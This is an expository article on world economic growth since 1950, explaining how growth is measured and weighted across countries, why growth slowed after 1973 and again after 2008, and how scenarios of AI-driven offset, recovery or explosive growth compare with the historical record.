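# AI and the slowdown in world economic growth since 1950

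## World growth since 1950 and how it is measured

World economic growth is the yearly percentage change in the total output of all countries, adjusted for inflation. It averaged 4.9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, faster than in any comparable period before or since, and economic historians call those years the Golden Age. For most of the time since then, it has been around 3 percent. The slowdown began long before modern artificial intelligence (AI), but AI has renewed debate about whether it will last. Some economists and AI researchers expect advanced AI to return growth to its postwar rate, and a few expect growth many times faster than any on record. Others doubt that AI will do more than keep growth from slowing further.

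Comparing these expectations with the past requires a figure for the slowdown. That figure depends on what one measures and, to a surprising degree, on how one combines data from different countries.

### Output, productivity and potential

A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services produced there in a year. If GDP rises by 6 percent while prices rise by 4 percent, the country has produced only about 2 percent more, and that 2 percent is the growth of real output. All growth rates below are for real output.

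Differences between growth rates look small and compound quickly. Output growing at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)^t times as large after t years. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

t = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 4.9 percent a year, the Golden Age rate, output doubles in 14.5 years. At 2.3 percent, a figure often given for the 1990s, it takes 30.5 years, and at 30 percent it takes 2.6 years. Over a 45-year working life, a person would see output double three times at the Golden Age rate and about one and a half times at the 1990s rate.

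Output per head is total output divided by population, and its growth is roughly output growth minus population growth. Most statements about postwar world growth rely on the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, who spent decades assembling output and population estimates for nearly every country. In *The World Economy* (2001), Maddison estimated that output grew 4.91 percent a year in the Golden Age and population grew 1.92 percent. Dividing 1.0491 by 1.0192 gives 1.0293, so output per head grew 2.93 percent a year.

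Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker where data on hours are unavailable. It can differ a lot from output per head. In 1998, by Maddison's figures, the French produced 98 percent as much per hour as Americans but only 72 percent as much per head. The difference between the two percentages comes from hours worked, which averaged 580 a year per inhabitant in France, including children and pensioners, and 791 in the United States.

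Workers also produce more per hour when they have more machines and buildings to work with. Total factor productivity is what remains of output growth once economists have subtracted the contributions of labour and capital:

growth of total factor productivity = g(output) − α × g(capital) − (1 − α) × g(labour)

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, capital contributes 1 point and labour about 0.7, which leaves 1.3 points for total factor productivity. Economists usually read this residual as technical progress and better organisation, though it also includes any errors in the other terms.

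Potential growth is the growth an economy can sustain at full employment and normal use of its capacity. Actual growth in a single year can be a poor guide to it. During the pandemic, world output fell by 2.7 percent in 2020 and rose by 6.7 percent in 2021, according to the *Statistical Appendix* (2026) that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes with its forecasts. Potential growth can't be observed directly, so economists usually estimate the trends in labour, capital and total factor productivity separately and combine them in an equation like the one above. The estimates therefore change whenever economists revise a trend.

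### Adding up countries

World growth is an average of national growth rates, weighted by each country's share of world output. Suppose the world consists of a rich country growing by 2 percent a year and a poor one growing by 6. If the rich country produces 60 percent of world output, world growth is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 percent. If its share falls to 40 percent, world growth rises to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 percent, even though each country is still growing at the same rate.

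Countries' shares of world output depend on how one converts their currencies into a common unit. The simple way is to use market exchange rates, but these understate how much poorer countries produce. A haircut in Delhi costs far less in dollars than a similar one in Zurich, as do rents, bus rides and most other things that people do not trade across borders. Purchasing-power weights correct for this by valuing every country's output at one common set of prices, which raises the share of poorer countries. For 2025 the IMF valued world output at 118 trillion dollars at market exchange rates and at 210 trillion at purchasing-power rates.

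Market rates are useful to an exporter or a bank that wants to know how much the world can spend on imports or repay in dollars. Purchasing-power weights are better for measuring the volume of goods and services that people produce and for making comparisons across half a century, and Maddison used them throughout.

Headlines routinely mix growth figures based on market-rate weights with those based on purchasing-power weights. In June 2026 the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) put world growth in 2025 at 2.9 percent. In October the IMF put it at 3.5 percent, as reported in the Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The two organisations hardly disagree about any large country, and both have China growing by 5.0 percent that year and the United States by 2.1 percent. But the World Bank's headline figure uses market-rate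 weights, while the IMF's uses purchasing-power weights. The World Bank's figure on purchasing-power weights, given in the same table, is also 3.5 percent.

In its April tables, the IMF put 2025 growth at 1.9 percent in advanced economies and 4.4 percent in emerging and developing ones. Its world total was 3.4 percent on purchasing-power weights, which implies that the developing group had a 60 percent share of world output. Its total at market rates was 2.9 percent, which implies a share of about 40 percent. These are also the shares in the invented example.

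World growth can also change because countries' shares of output change. If the two imaginary countries start with 60 and 40 percent of output and grow at 2 and 6 percent a year for ten years, the poor country's share rises to just under half. World growth rises from 3.6 to 4.0 percent, although neither country has sped up. World growth can therefore stay flat while growth within countries slows, as long as the faster-growing countries keep gaining share, and something like this has happened since 1973.

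### Where 4.9 and 2.3 percent come from

In *Structural Contradictions of the Global Neoliberal Regime* (2000), the American economist James Crotty gave average world growth of 4.9 percent for the Golden Age of 1950–73, 3.4 percent for 1974–79, 3.3 percent for the 1980s and 2.3 percent for 1990–99. People often compare the first and last figures to show how far growth has fallen. Crotty blamed the decline on weak demand under deregulated markets.

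The fall from 4.9 to 2.3 percent compares figures from two different series. According to an endnote, the 4.9 percent is from Maddison's 1995 book, *Monitoring the World Economy*, and everything after 1973 is from successive reports of UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. The endnote does not give the weights behind the UNCTAD figures, but United Nations bodies have usually preferred market exchange rates, which would lower the later figures relative to Maddison's.

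The two series agree quite well on the period after 1973 as a whole, so joining them does not distort the comparison much. Averaging Crotty's three later figures over their 26 years gives about 2.9 percent, and Maddison's own estimate for 1973–98, on the same basis as the 4.9, is 3.01 percent. The popular comparison is misleading because it uses the 1990s, an unusually bad decade for total world growth. The planned economies of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union collapsed at the start of the decade, and Maddison estimates that their share of world output fell from 12.9 percent in 1973 to 5.3 percent in 1998. A slowdown of about 1.9 points, from 4.9 to 3.0 percent, describes what happened after 1973 more fairly than one of 2.6 points.

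Maddison's estimates also changed little when he revised them. His 1995 book put growth at 4.9 percent for the Golden Age and 3.0 percent for 1973–92, almost exactly the 2001 figures. Economists at the University of Groningen have since taken over the data as the Maddison Project, whose 2023 release values output in 2011 prices instead of the 1990 prices Maddison used. Changing the base year changes every country's weight, which can shift the world average by a few tenths of a point but is unlikely to remove a drop of nearly two points. In the 2003 companion volume, *The World Economy: Historical Statistics*, Maddison called the statistical basis for Africa weaker than elsewhere, but Africa produced only 3 to 4 percent of world output throughout the period, so errors there barely affect the total.

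### The record by period

World growth averaged 3.2 percent in the 2010s, going by the World Bank's (2026) announcement of its June 2026 forecasts, which described growth of 2.8 percent as 0.4 percentage points below that decade's average. The figures for 2020–25 below are compound averages of the IMF's yearly rates.

| Period | World growth, percent a year | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | 4.9 | purchasing-power | Maddison |
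| 1973–98 | 3.0 | purchasing-power | Maddison |
| 1974–79 | 3.4 | not stated | Crotty, from UNCTAD |
| 1980–89 | 3.3 | not stated | Crotty, from UNCTAD |
| 1990–99 | 2.3 | not stated | Crotty, from UNCTAD |
| 2008–17 | 3.3 | purchasing-power | IMF |
| 2008–17 | 2.4 | market-rate | IMF |
| 2010s | 3.2 | market-rate | World Bank |
| 2020–25 | 2.9 | purchasing-power | IMF |
| 2020–25 | 2.5 | market-rate | IMF |

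Read on purchasing-power weights alone, the sequence is 4.9, 3.0, 3.3 and 2.9 percent. That is one large step down in the 1970s and then something close to a plateau. (The two averages for 2008–17 include the recession that followed the financial crisis, and the low market-rate figure owes a good deal to it.)

Growth has risen and fallen from decade to decade rather than declining steadily. It recovered to an average of about 3.4 percent in the 2000s, one percentage point above Crotty's figure for the 1990s, then eased again in the 2010s. *The sluggish 2020s extend a multi-decade plateau in global growth*, from the data company Macrobond, compares decade averages since 1960 and finds the 2020s the weakest so far, with the 1990s only slightly better. The comparison dates from the fifth year of the 2020s and gives heavy weight to the pandemic, so the ranking may change. Even so, growth was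 weaker in the 1990s than in either of the next two decades, which does not fit a steady decline since 1973.

During the plateau in world growth, growth fell in rich countries and rose in poorer ones. Splitting the world total by Maddison's regional shares shows that in the Golden Age, Western Europe, Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together grew by about 4.8 percent a year, and the rest of the world by about 5.0 percent. From 1973 to 1998, the same rich group grew by about 2.6 percent a year and the rest by about 3.5 percent. For 2008–17, the IMF gives 1.3 percent for advanced economies and 5.0 percent for emerging and developing ones. The two sets of groups do not match exactly, since the IMF now counts South Korea, Taiwan and several others as advanced, but the pattern is too strong to be explained by that difference. The world total held up because the faster-growing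 countries sped up and also came to produce a larger share of world output. Asia without Japan went from 16 percent of world output in 1973 to 30 percent in 1998.

In the Golden Age, rich and poor countries grew at nearly the same pace, so it hardly matters how they are weighted. World growth comes out at about 4.9 percent whether the rich group makes up 60 percent of world output, as it does in Maddison's prices, or 80 percent, which is nearer its share at market exchange rates. Today the choice of weights changes the result by more than half a point. The slowdown since the Golden Age therefore appears to be 2.0 points using the World Bank's latest headline figure but 1.4 using the IMF's, and the 0.6-point difference comes entirely from the figure for recent growth.

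Potential growth has declined more smoothly than actual growth because it leaves out booms and slumps. World Bank economists have put it at around 3.5 percent a year for the world in the 2000s and a little over 2.5 percent in the 2010s, and they expect not much more than 2 percent in the 2020s. The Bank normally uses market-rate weights, so these estimates are best compared with the 2.9 percent growth figure for 2025, not the IMF's 3.5 percent. In *Resilient growth but with increasing fragilities*, Cormann (2025), the secretary-general of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), put potential growth per head in its mostly rich member countries at 1.4 percent a year, down from about 2.2 percent in the late 1990s. These estimates are the main evidence that growth would go on slowing if nothing changed, but they are also the least certain figures here because they all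 depend on judgements about trends.

### The forecasts of 2026

The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 came out during an energy crisis. War in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, and forecasters revised their numbers throughout the year.

The World Bank's forecast was the lowest, partly because the Bank published it in June and partly because of how it weights countries. The Bank expected growth of 2.5 percent in 2026 and 2.8 percent in 2027, or 2.9 and 3.4 percent with purchasing-power weights. The IMF's October outlook had 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to the Khaleej Times. Weighting explains 0.4 points of the 0.6-point gap between the two headline forecasts for 2026, and later information or a different judgement explains the other 0.2. For 2027, weighting explains the whole gap.

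The OECD published its forecast last, on 4 December. The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026) reports that it expected world growth of 3.2 percent in 2026 and 3.3 percent in both 2027 and 2028, up from September forecasts of 2.9 percent for 2026 and 3.0 percent for 2027. The OECD also uses purchasing-power weights, so its figures can be compared with the IMF's.

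Some of the weakness in 2026 is temporary. The IMF estimated that the closure of the strait cut world growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and would have cut it by 0.9 points if nobody had found other supplies or drawn down stocks, according to the Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Without the closure, growth in 2026 would have been close to its 2025 rate.

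These forecasts already include AI, mostly as spending. The IMF attributed its small upgrade largely to investment in AI infrastructure, which raised growth in the countries building data centres and, even more, in those supplying the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. Building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction whether or not its computers later raise productivity, so the upgrade is weak evidence about AI's long-run effect on growth.

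The IMF expected world growth to change little by 2031. Its April projection for that year was 3.1 percent on purchasing-power weights and 2.4 percent at market rates. The official forecasts do not show growth returning to its postwar pace or exceeding it.

### Growth per head, then and now

Total output is the wrong yardstick for living standards, and the comparison with the Golden Age changes considerably once population comes into it.

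The IMF's tables give growth in output per head for groups of countries but not for the world, so the world figure has to be calculated. In 2025, output in advanced economies grew by 1.9 percent and output per head by 1.6 percent, which implies population growth of about 0.3 percent. In emerging and developing economies, output grew by 4.4 percent and output per head by 3.4 percent, which implies population growth of about 1.0 percent. About six in seven people live in the developing group, so world population grew by about 0.9 percent. World output grew by 3.5 percent, so world output per head grew by about 2.6 percent.

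Maddison's figures for growth per head, also on purchasing-power weights, were 2.9 percent for the Golden Age and 1.3 percent for 1973–98. By this measure, growth in 2025 was much closer to the Golden Age rate than to the 1973–98 rate. That was a fairly good year, but the average for 2020–25, which includes the pandemic, was about 2.0 percent, and the IMF's forecast for 2026 implies about 2.2 percent. Both are well above the 1973–98 rate.

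World output grew 1.4 percentage points more slowly in 2025 than in the Golden Age. Population growth fell by about 1.0 point, from 1.9 to 0.9 percent, which accounts for around 70 percent of the gap in 2025, or about half of it on the 2020–25 average. Measured with the same kind of weights in both periods, growth per head was about a third of a point lower in 2025 than in the Golden Age. Subtracting population growth from the World Bank's 2.9 percent gives 2.0 percent per head for 2025, which makes the loss look like nearly a point because the comparison mixes different kinds of weights.

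The world average again hides a difference between rich and poorer countries. To a first approximation, growth per head has slowed only in the rich ones. In Maddison's group of rich countries, output per head grew by 3.7 percent a year in the Golden Age, while in the IMF's advanced economies it grew by 1.6 percent in 2025. In the developing economies it grew by 3.4 percent in 2025. During the Golden Age, growth averaged 2.6 percent a year in the 15 Asian economies that later grew fastest and 2.9 percent in the other poorer regions together, although two of those other regions exceeded the 2025 figure. Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union grew by 3.5 percent a year, and the rest of Asia, excluding Japan, by 4.1 percent. Growth in the poorer countries has been very uneven, with China and India behind much of it, so the group's average does not mean that all of them did well.

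### Offset, recovery and explosive growth

Claims that AI will "raise growth" can refer to three very different outcomes, which can be distinguished using the figures above.

**Offset** is the outcome in which AI only prevents growth from slowing further. World growth would stay at about 3 to 3.5 percent on purchasing-power weights, with AI making up for the effects of ageing populations and slower technical progress. The statistics would look the same as if AI had done nothing. Only estimates of potential growth could indicate what growth would have been without AI, and so whether AI had added half a percentage point or a full one.

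**Recovery** here means that growth in total world output returns to about its Golden Age rate of 4.9 percent. That is 1.4 points above the 3.5 percent of 2025, and the increase would have to last for decades, not just for the length of an investment boom. It would also require more from productivity than the Golden Age did, because population growth supplied 1.9 of the 4.9 points then and would supply only 0.9 now. Output per head would therefore have to grow by about 4.0 percent a year, a third faster than the Golden Age average. Matching only the Golden Age's growth per head would take total growth of about 3.9 percent, and forecasters do not always say which of the two they mean.

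**Explosive growth** is world output growing by 30 percent a year or more. The threshold is deliberately too high for an ordinary boom to cross. Growth of 8 or 10 percent year after year would be far above the 4.9 percent that marks recovery, but well short of explosive. At 30 percent, the world would add about 35 trillion dollars to its 2025 output in a single year, at market exchange rates, compared with the 3 to 4 trillion it actually adds. After ten years at that rate, output would be almost 14 times as large.

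No large economy has come near 30 percent annual growth since the Second World War. Japan, the fastest grower in Maddison's regional table for the Golden Age, averaged 9.3 percent. A few very small economies have passed 30 percent. Guyana, which has fewer than a million people, grew by 44 percent in 2020, 63 percent in 2022, 34 percent in 2023 and 44 percent in 2024, according to the IMF, after oil companies began pumping from large offshore fields. This was possible because foreign firms brought in the equipment and the rest of the world bought the oil. The world as a whole has no outside suppliers or customers, so it would have to produce both the new machines and the demand for what they make.

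## Why world growth slowed: population, catch-up and the planned economies

World growth fell by about 1.9 percentage points after 1973, and how much of that AI could restore depends partly on why it fell. Some of the causes were one-time events, such as the end of Europe's postwar rebuilding and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Others, such as ageing populations, still hold growth down.

### Population and output per head

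Slower population growth explains little of the first drop. In Maddison's estimates, weaker growth in output per head accounts for 1.6 of the 1.9 percentage points, or 84 percent. In his revised tables in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), which cover three more years, the share is 82 percent.

The same split gives a different result for recent years. The table uses purchasing-power weights throughout. Its first two rows come from Maddison, and the last two combine IMF output figures with world population growth.

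| Period | Output, percent a year | Population | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 1973–98 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 2008–17 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2020–25 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Slower population growth accounts for a little under half of the gap in world growth between the Golden Age and 2008–17, and for nearly the same share of the gap between the Golden Age and 2020–25. World growth in 2020–25 was almost the same as in 1973–98 because growth per head had recovered by about 0.7 points but slower population growth had cancelled the gain.

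Population growth stayed high for so long because birth rates in poorer countries had only just begun to fall. According to *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth after World War II* (Fogel 2005), leading demographers were giving up by 1973 on the theory that birth rates fall after death rates do. Fertility in poorer countries then began to fall almost immediately. Between 1970 and 2003 it went from 4.8 to 1.7 children per woman in China, from 5.4 to 3.1 in India and from 5.2 to 1.3 in South Korea.

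A fall in births takes about two decades to reach the labour force. Until then it raises output per head, because each worker has fewer children to support. Later the smaller generations reach working age while the larger ones retire, and the labour force grows more slowly or shrinks. In *Slowdown in Global Medium-Term Growth*, a chapter of the IMF's April 2024 outlook, Li, Maggi and colleagues (2024) found that since 2008 the working-age population had grown more slowly in countries making up 92 percent of the world economy, and was shrinking in countries making up 44 percent. Most rich countries outside the United States partly offset this by drawing more women and older people into work.

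Li and colleagues expected the world's labour supply to grow by only 0.3 percent a year by 2030, less than a third of its average in the decade before the pandemic. This fall of at least 0.6 percentage points would reduce output growth by about 0.4 points if labour receives two thirds of income, as growth accounts usually assume. Ageing is therefore still slowing growth, and its effect is getting stronger.

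### Which regions lost growth

The table uses Maddison's 2001 figures to show each region's contribution to world growth, which is its growth rate multiplied by its average share of world output. The rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Region | 1950–73, points | 1973–98, points | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 1.25 | 0.49 | −0.76 |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 0.63 | −0.05 | −0.68 |
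| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 1.13 | 0.75 | −0.38 |
| Japan | 0.50 | 0.23 | −0.27 |
| Latin America | 0.44 | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| Africa | 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Asia except Japan | 0.83 | 1.25 | +0.43 |
| World | 4.9 | 3.0 | −1.9 |

Western Europe and Japan together account for about one percentage point of the slowdown in world growth, and the planned economies of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union account for another 0.7. The United States and the other English-speaking settler countries contributed less than one might expect given how much economists have written about them. Without faster growth in the rest of Asia, world growth would have slowed by 2.3 points instead of 1.9.

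### How catch-up growth works

Western Europe and Japan had been growing faster than they could sustain. Fogel puts growth of income per head in Golden Age Western Europe at about 3.8 percent a year, twice the long-run average of 1.9 percent for the world's leading economies. Most of the excess was catch-up growth, the fast growth of a poorer country that adopts methods already used at the frontier. The frontier is the group of countries with the highest productivity, usually represented by the United States.

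Postwar growth came first from rebuilding. The war had destroyed factories, railways and housing, but most of the people who knew how to run them were still there. Repairing one bridge can bring a whole railway line back into use, so the first investments produced unusually large gains. American aid also let firms replace what they had lost with newer equipment. Maddison notes that Japanese workers in 1950 were nearly as well educated as Western Europeans and had learned many technical skills in military service, although their country was much poorer. This one-time source of growth had largely run out by the end of the 1950s.

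Growth also came from workers leaving farms for more productive jobs in towns. Suppose half of a country's workers farm and produce 1 unit each, while the other half work in towns and produce 3. Average output is 2 units. If one worker in every hundred moves to town each year, the average rises by 0.02 units, or 1 percent, even though nobody has invented anything or become better at a job. This growth lasts only until the farms have few workers left to spare. In Japan, nearly half of all workers still farmed in 1950, but fewer than one in seven did by 1973. Rich countries have exhausted this source of growth, but India and much of Africa still benefit from it.

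The largest gains came from imported American methods. Between about 1890 and 1950, American firms developed mass production and mass distribution, helped by the world's largest single market and by cheap energy. The textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth* points out that other industrial countries could not fully copy these methods in the first half of the century. After the war, they could import decades of proven techniques. Falling trade barriers also gave a Dutch or Italian factory enough customers to justify an assembly line. World exports rose from 5.5 percent of output in 1950 to 10.5 percent in 1973.

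Each method can be imported only once, so the effect fades as the gap closes. A simple formula captures this:

g = g(frontier) + c × ln(y(frontier) / y)

Here g is the follower's growth in output per head, y is its level of output per head, and c is the share of the logarithmic gap with the frontier that closes each year. When the follower's output per head equals the frontier's, the logarithm is zero and the follower grows only as fast as the frontier.

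In 1950, Maddison's 2003 figures put output per head at 9,561 dollars in the United States and 1,921 in Japan, in 1990 prices. The ratio is 4.98 and its logarithm 1.61. By 1973 the levels were 16,689 and 11,434, which gives a ratio of 1.46 and a logarithm of 0.38. For the gap to shrink that much in 23 years, c must be about 0.063. American output per head grew by about 2.4 percent a year, so the formula gives:

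1950: 2.4 + 6.3 × 1.61 = 12.5 percent

1973: 2.4 + 6.3 × 0.38 = 4.8 percent

The average matches Japan's actual 8.1 percent because c was chosen to make it match. The formula fits the path within the period less well, since Japan grew faster in the 1960s than in the 1950s. The years after 1973 are a better test. With the same c and slower American growth of 1.9 percent, Japan should have averaged 3.0 percent a year from 1973 to 2001, but it averaged 2.1 percent. The formula therefore accounts for about 5 of the 6 points by which Japanese growth fell. Most of the remaining point comes from the 1990s, when share and land prices had collapsed and Japan stopped catching up.

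Germany fits the formula better when output is measured per hour worked rather than per head. Its output per head rose from 41 to 72 percent of the American level between 1950 and 1973, then fell to 67 percent by 2001. But annual hours worked per inhabitant also fell, from 811 in 1973 to 670 in 1998, while American hours rose from 704 to 791. German output per hour continued to converge, rising from 62 to 77 percent of the American level.

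The formula fits Western Europe well when applied to output per hour. Maddison puts Western Europe at 44 percent of the American level in 1950 and 68 percent in 1973, which implies that about 3.3 percent of the gap closed each year. At that pace it would have reached 84 percent by 1998, and Maddison's figure for that year is 83. European productivity growth still fell from 4.8 to 2.3 percent a year after 1973, because the gap was smaller and American productivity was growing more slowly. Closing the gap added about 1.9 points to yearly growth before 1973 and 0.8 afterwards, while American productivity growth fell from 2.8 to 1.5 percent.

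By this estimate, about half of Western Europe's productivity slowdown would have happened regardless of what happened in the United States. The estimate for the other half rests on the formula's assumption that when productivity growth slows at the frontier, it slows by the same amount in the countries behind it. That seems likely for countries already close to the frontier and less likely for those far behind, which still have many older methods to adopt. Western Europe and Japan could catch up rapidly only once, but slow technical progress at the frontier continues to affect them.

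### The planned economies

A country with a wide productivity gap won't necessarily close it. The Soviet Union had less than half of Western Europe's productivity in 1973, so by the formula it should have had decades of fast growth ahead. Instead, its growth per head slowed from 3.4 percent a year in the Golden Age to 0.7 percent in 1973–90, before the collapse had begun.

Maddison blames the Soviet slowdown on growing inefficiency, military spending and the rising cost of natural resources. Soviet firms wasted materials because they bought them for less than the cost of production, and they hoarded them in case of shortages. The Soviet economy used four times as much steel per unit of output as the American one. The armed forces and the space programme took about 15 percent of output, nearly three times the American share. As the more accessible oil and minerals ran down, the state had to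 extract them from Siberia at much greater expense.

From 1990 to 1998, output per head in the former Soviet Union fell by 6.9 percent a year, a total loss of 43 percent. Total output was 1.13 trillion dollars in 1998, in 1990 prices, so it must have been about 2.0 trillion in 1990. That drop equals 2.6 percent of world output in 1998. If Soviet output had stood still, world growth would have been about 0.3 points a year higher over those eight years, and if it had grown by 3 percent a year, about 0.5 points higher. In Crotty's figures, world growth falls by a full point between the 1980s and the 1990s. The Soviet collapse probably explains between a third and a half of that, although his series may weight countries differently.

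Living standards fell less than output. Russia's output in 1998 was 42 percent below its 1990 level, but household consumption was only 11 percent lower. Much of the lost output was weapons, which the new government stopped buying, and investment, which fell by more than 80 percent.

Eastern Europe did better. Its output per head was about the same in 1998 as in 1990, and in Poland it grew by 3.4 percent a year. These countries had a great deal to catch up on. *The Reality of Economic Growth* compares formerly communist countries with neighbours and finds output per head 67 percent lower in Hungary than in Austria, 51 percent lower in the Czech Republic than in Germany and 94 percent lower in North Korea than in South Korea. Some of the other pairs are weaker evidence. Poland and Sweden, for instance, differed in far more than their economic systems. The collapse was a one-time event, and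 by 2001 it had begun to reverse. Output in the former Soviet Union grew by about 6 percent a year in the three years after 1998.

Many other poor countries also stopped catching up. Maddison classes 168 economies as "faltering", including most of Africa, Latin America and the former Soviet bloc. Their output per head kept pace with the rest of the world's in the Golden Age but shrank by 0.2 percent a year in 1973–98. So c differs between countries and can fall to zero. The economist Robert Lucas argues that convergence follows simple and stable laws only in economies open to the rest of the world. The Soviet case fits this argument well, and barriers to openness still hold back many of the poorest countries.

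### China and India

China and India began to catch up just as Western Europe and Japan had less catching up left to do. Between the Golden Age and 1973–2001, output growth rose from 5.0 to 6.7 percent a year in China and from 3.5 to 5.1 percent in India. With each country's growth weighted by its average share of world output, their combined contribution to world growth rose from less than 0.4 percentage points to 0.8. That increase is about as large as the whole gain for Asia in the regional table.

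China and India added more to world growth in the 2000s, when China grew by roughly 10 percent a year and India by roughly 7. In 2001 China produced 12.3 percent of world output and India 5.4 percent. At those shares, the two countries would have added about 1.6 percentage points a year to world growth, and their actual contribution rose during the decade as China's share grew. Their growth and the end of the Soviet decline are the main reasons world growth per head recovered after the 1990s.

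China now adds less to world growth than it did at the end of that decade. It grew by 5.0 percent in 2025 and produces nearly a fifth of world output at purchasing-power weights, so it contributes about one percentage point. If it still grew by 10 percent, it would contribute about two. India's growth has held up much better, but its economy is less than half the size of China's and can't yet make up the difference.

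Much of China's slowdown is what the catch-up formula predicts. China's output per head was about 13 percent of the American level in 2001 and is now roughly a third of it. The logarithm of the gap has fallen from about 2.1 to 1.1, which would cut the catch-up part of growth nearly in half. The same logic applied to Japan, a far smaller country, after 1973. The narrowing gap will keep lowering China's growth as long as China keeps catching up. India is at an earlier stage and could grow quickly for decades. Maddison projected that by 2030 Asia's share of world income would be close to its 1820 level of 59 percent.

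### What happened in 1973

Growth in the rich countries dropped suddenly, rather than fading gradually as catch-up growth should. Three things went wrong for them at about the same time. Inflation accelerated, and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates to the dollar broke down. Then OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, restricted supply, and the price of crude oil quadrupled between 1972 and 1974.

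Of the proposed causes, higher oil prices best fit the timing of the slowdown. Firms had to scrap machines that used too much energy and save fuel with money they might have spent on producing more. But *The Reality of Economic Growth* argues that oil was too small an expense to cause such a large slowdown. Energy made up less than 4 percent of a typical firm's costs, while the slowdown eventually left US output more than a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, but American productivity growth did not recover until about 1995.

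The size of the slowdown in each country points to catch-up instead. These figures from the same chapter are for output per worker:

| Country | 1950–73, percent a year | 1973–95, percent a year | Fall, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 7.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| West Germany | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| France | 4.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Italy | 4.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| United States | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Canada | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
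| Britain | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Growth slowed most in the four countries that had been catching up fastest. They also depended heavily on imported oil, so this pattern rules out the oil explanation only when combined with the fact that growth did not recover after 1986. The 1973 price rise was a one-time shock. New shocks can still occur, as when the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026, but they usually lower growth for a year or two, not two decades.

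The end of fixed exchange rates mattered mainly because it changed policy. Export volumes still grew much faster than output, although their growth slowed from 7.9 percent a year in the Golden Age to 5.1 percent in 1973–98. But governments had lost the rule that anchored their monetary policy, just as inflation was rising. In Maddison's account, they gave up full employment as their main goal and concentrated on stable prices. Western European unemployment rose from an average of 2.6 percent in the Golden Age to 10.7 percent in 1994–98, partly because governments prolonged tight policies to qualify for the single currency.

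This did great harm to the unemployed, but it explains little of the slowdown. Hours worked per inhabitant in Western Europe fell by 0.8 percent a year during the Golden Age, as people took longer holidays and stayed longer in school. After 1973 they fell by only 0.5 percent a year. Slower growth in output per hour accounts for 2.5 of the 2.7 points by which Western Europe's growth declined.

Crotty and others who blame weak demand could reply that it also slowed productivity growth, because firms with idle capacity have little reason to buy new machines. But productivity growth fell by nearly half in the United States between 1973 and 1998, even though the country kept demand high and the share of its population in work rose from 41 to 49 percent. The breakdown of fixed exchange rates was a one-time event, and Western Europe's long effort to reduce inflation had succeeded by the late 1990s.

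Weaker investment may be more of a symptom than a cause. Firms invest less when they have fewer profitable methods to import, and adding capital does not help much by itself. By the early 1990s, Japan had nearly a quarter more capital per worker than Western Europe but much lower productivity. The Soviet Union also invested heavily, with poor results. Still, high real interest rates after 1982 probably discouraged some useful projects, and low investment has been a problem again since the financial crisis of 2008.

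The year 1973 was also less of a turning point outside the rich countries. Latin America had never seriously followed the Bretton Woods rules, and its output per head grew about 2.6 percent a year in 1973–80, as fast as in the Golden Age, largely on borrowed money. When the United States raised interest rates to stop inflation, the real cost of floating-rate dollar debt rose from minus 8.7 percent in 1977–80 to nearly 16 percent in 1981–83. Mexico stopped paying its debts in 1982, and lenders withdrew from the region. The crisis was also a one-time event, but it lasted a decade, and the region's output per head shrank by 0.7 percent a year during the 1980s.

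The shocks of the early 1970s probably played a limited part in the slowdown. They made it abrupt and determined when it began in the rich countries, but they do not explain why growth failed to recover once prices had settled. It is much more likely that growth stayed low because countries had less catching up left to do and the technological frontier was advancing more slowly.

### The slowdown since 2008

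A second, smaller slowdown began with the financial crisis of 2008. Li and colleagues divided the growth of 140 countries into the contributions of labour, capital and total factor productivity. Slower growth in total factor productivity accounted for more than half of the decline in advanced and emerging economies, and for nearly all of it in low-income countries. In advanced economies, annual productivity growth fell from 1.3 percent in 1995–2000 to 0.2 percent after the pandemic. In emerging economies, it fell from 2.5 percent in 2001–07 to 0.7 percent.

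Li and colleagues found that one reason was that capital and workers increasingly ended up in the wrong firms. If a bakery gets twice as much out of each oven as its rival but can't borrow to expand, the town has less bread than its ovens could produce. To look for this problem, they compared revenue per unit of input across firms in the same industry. The gaps between firms had widened, and they estimate that this took 0.6 points a year off total factor productivity growth. Li and Noureldin (2024), in *World Must Prioritize Productivity Reforms to Revive Medium-Term Growth*, add that productivity growth could have been 50 percent higher without the wider gaps.

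The estimate is less certain than the overall breakdown because errors in company accounts can look like misallocation, and gaps between firms also widen during normal progress, when a few firms adopt a new technique before the others. Li and colleagues attribute two thirds of the misallocation at any given time to lasting obstacles and the rest to temporary shocks, so most of this cause remains.

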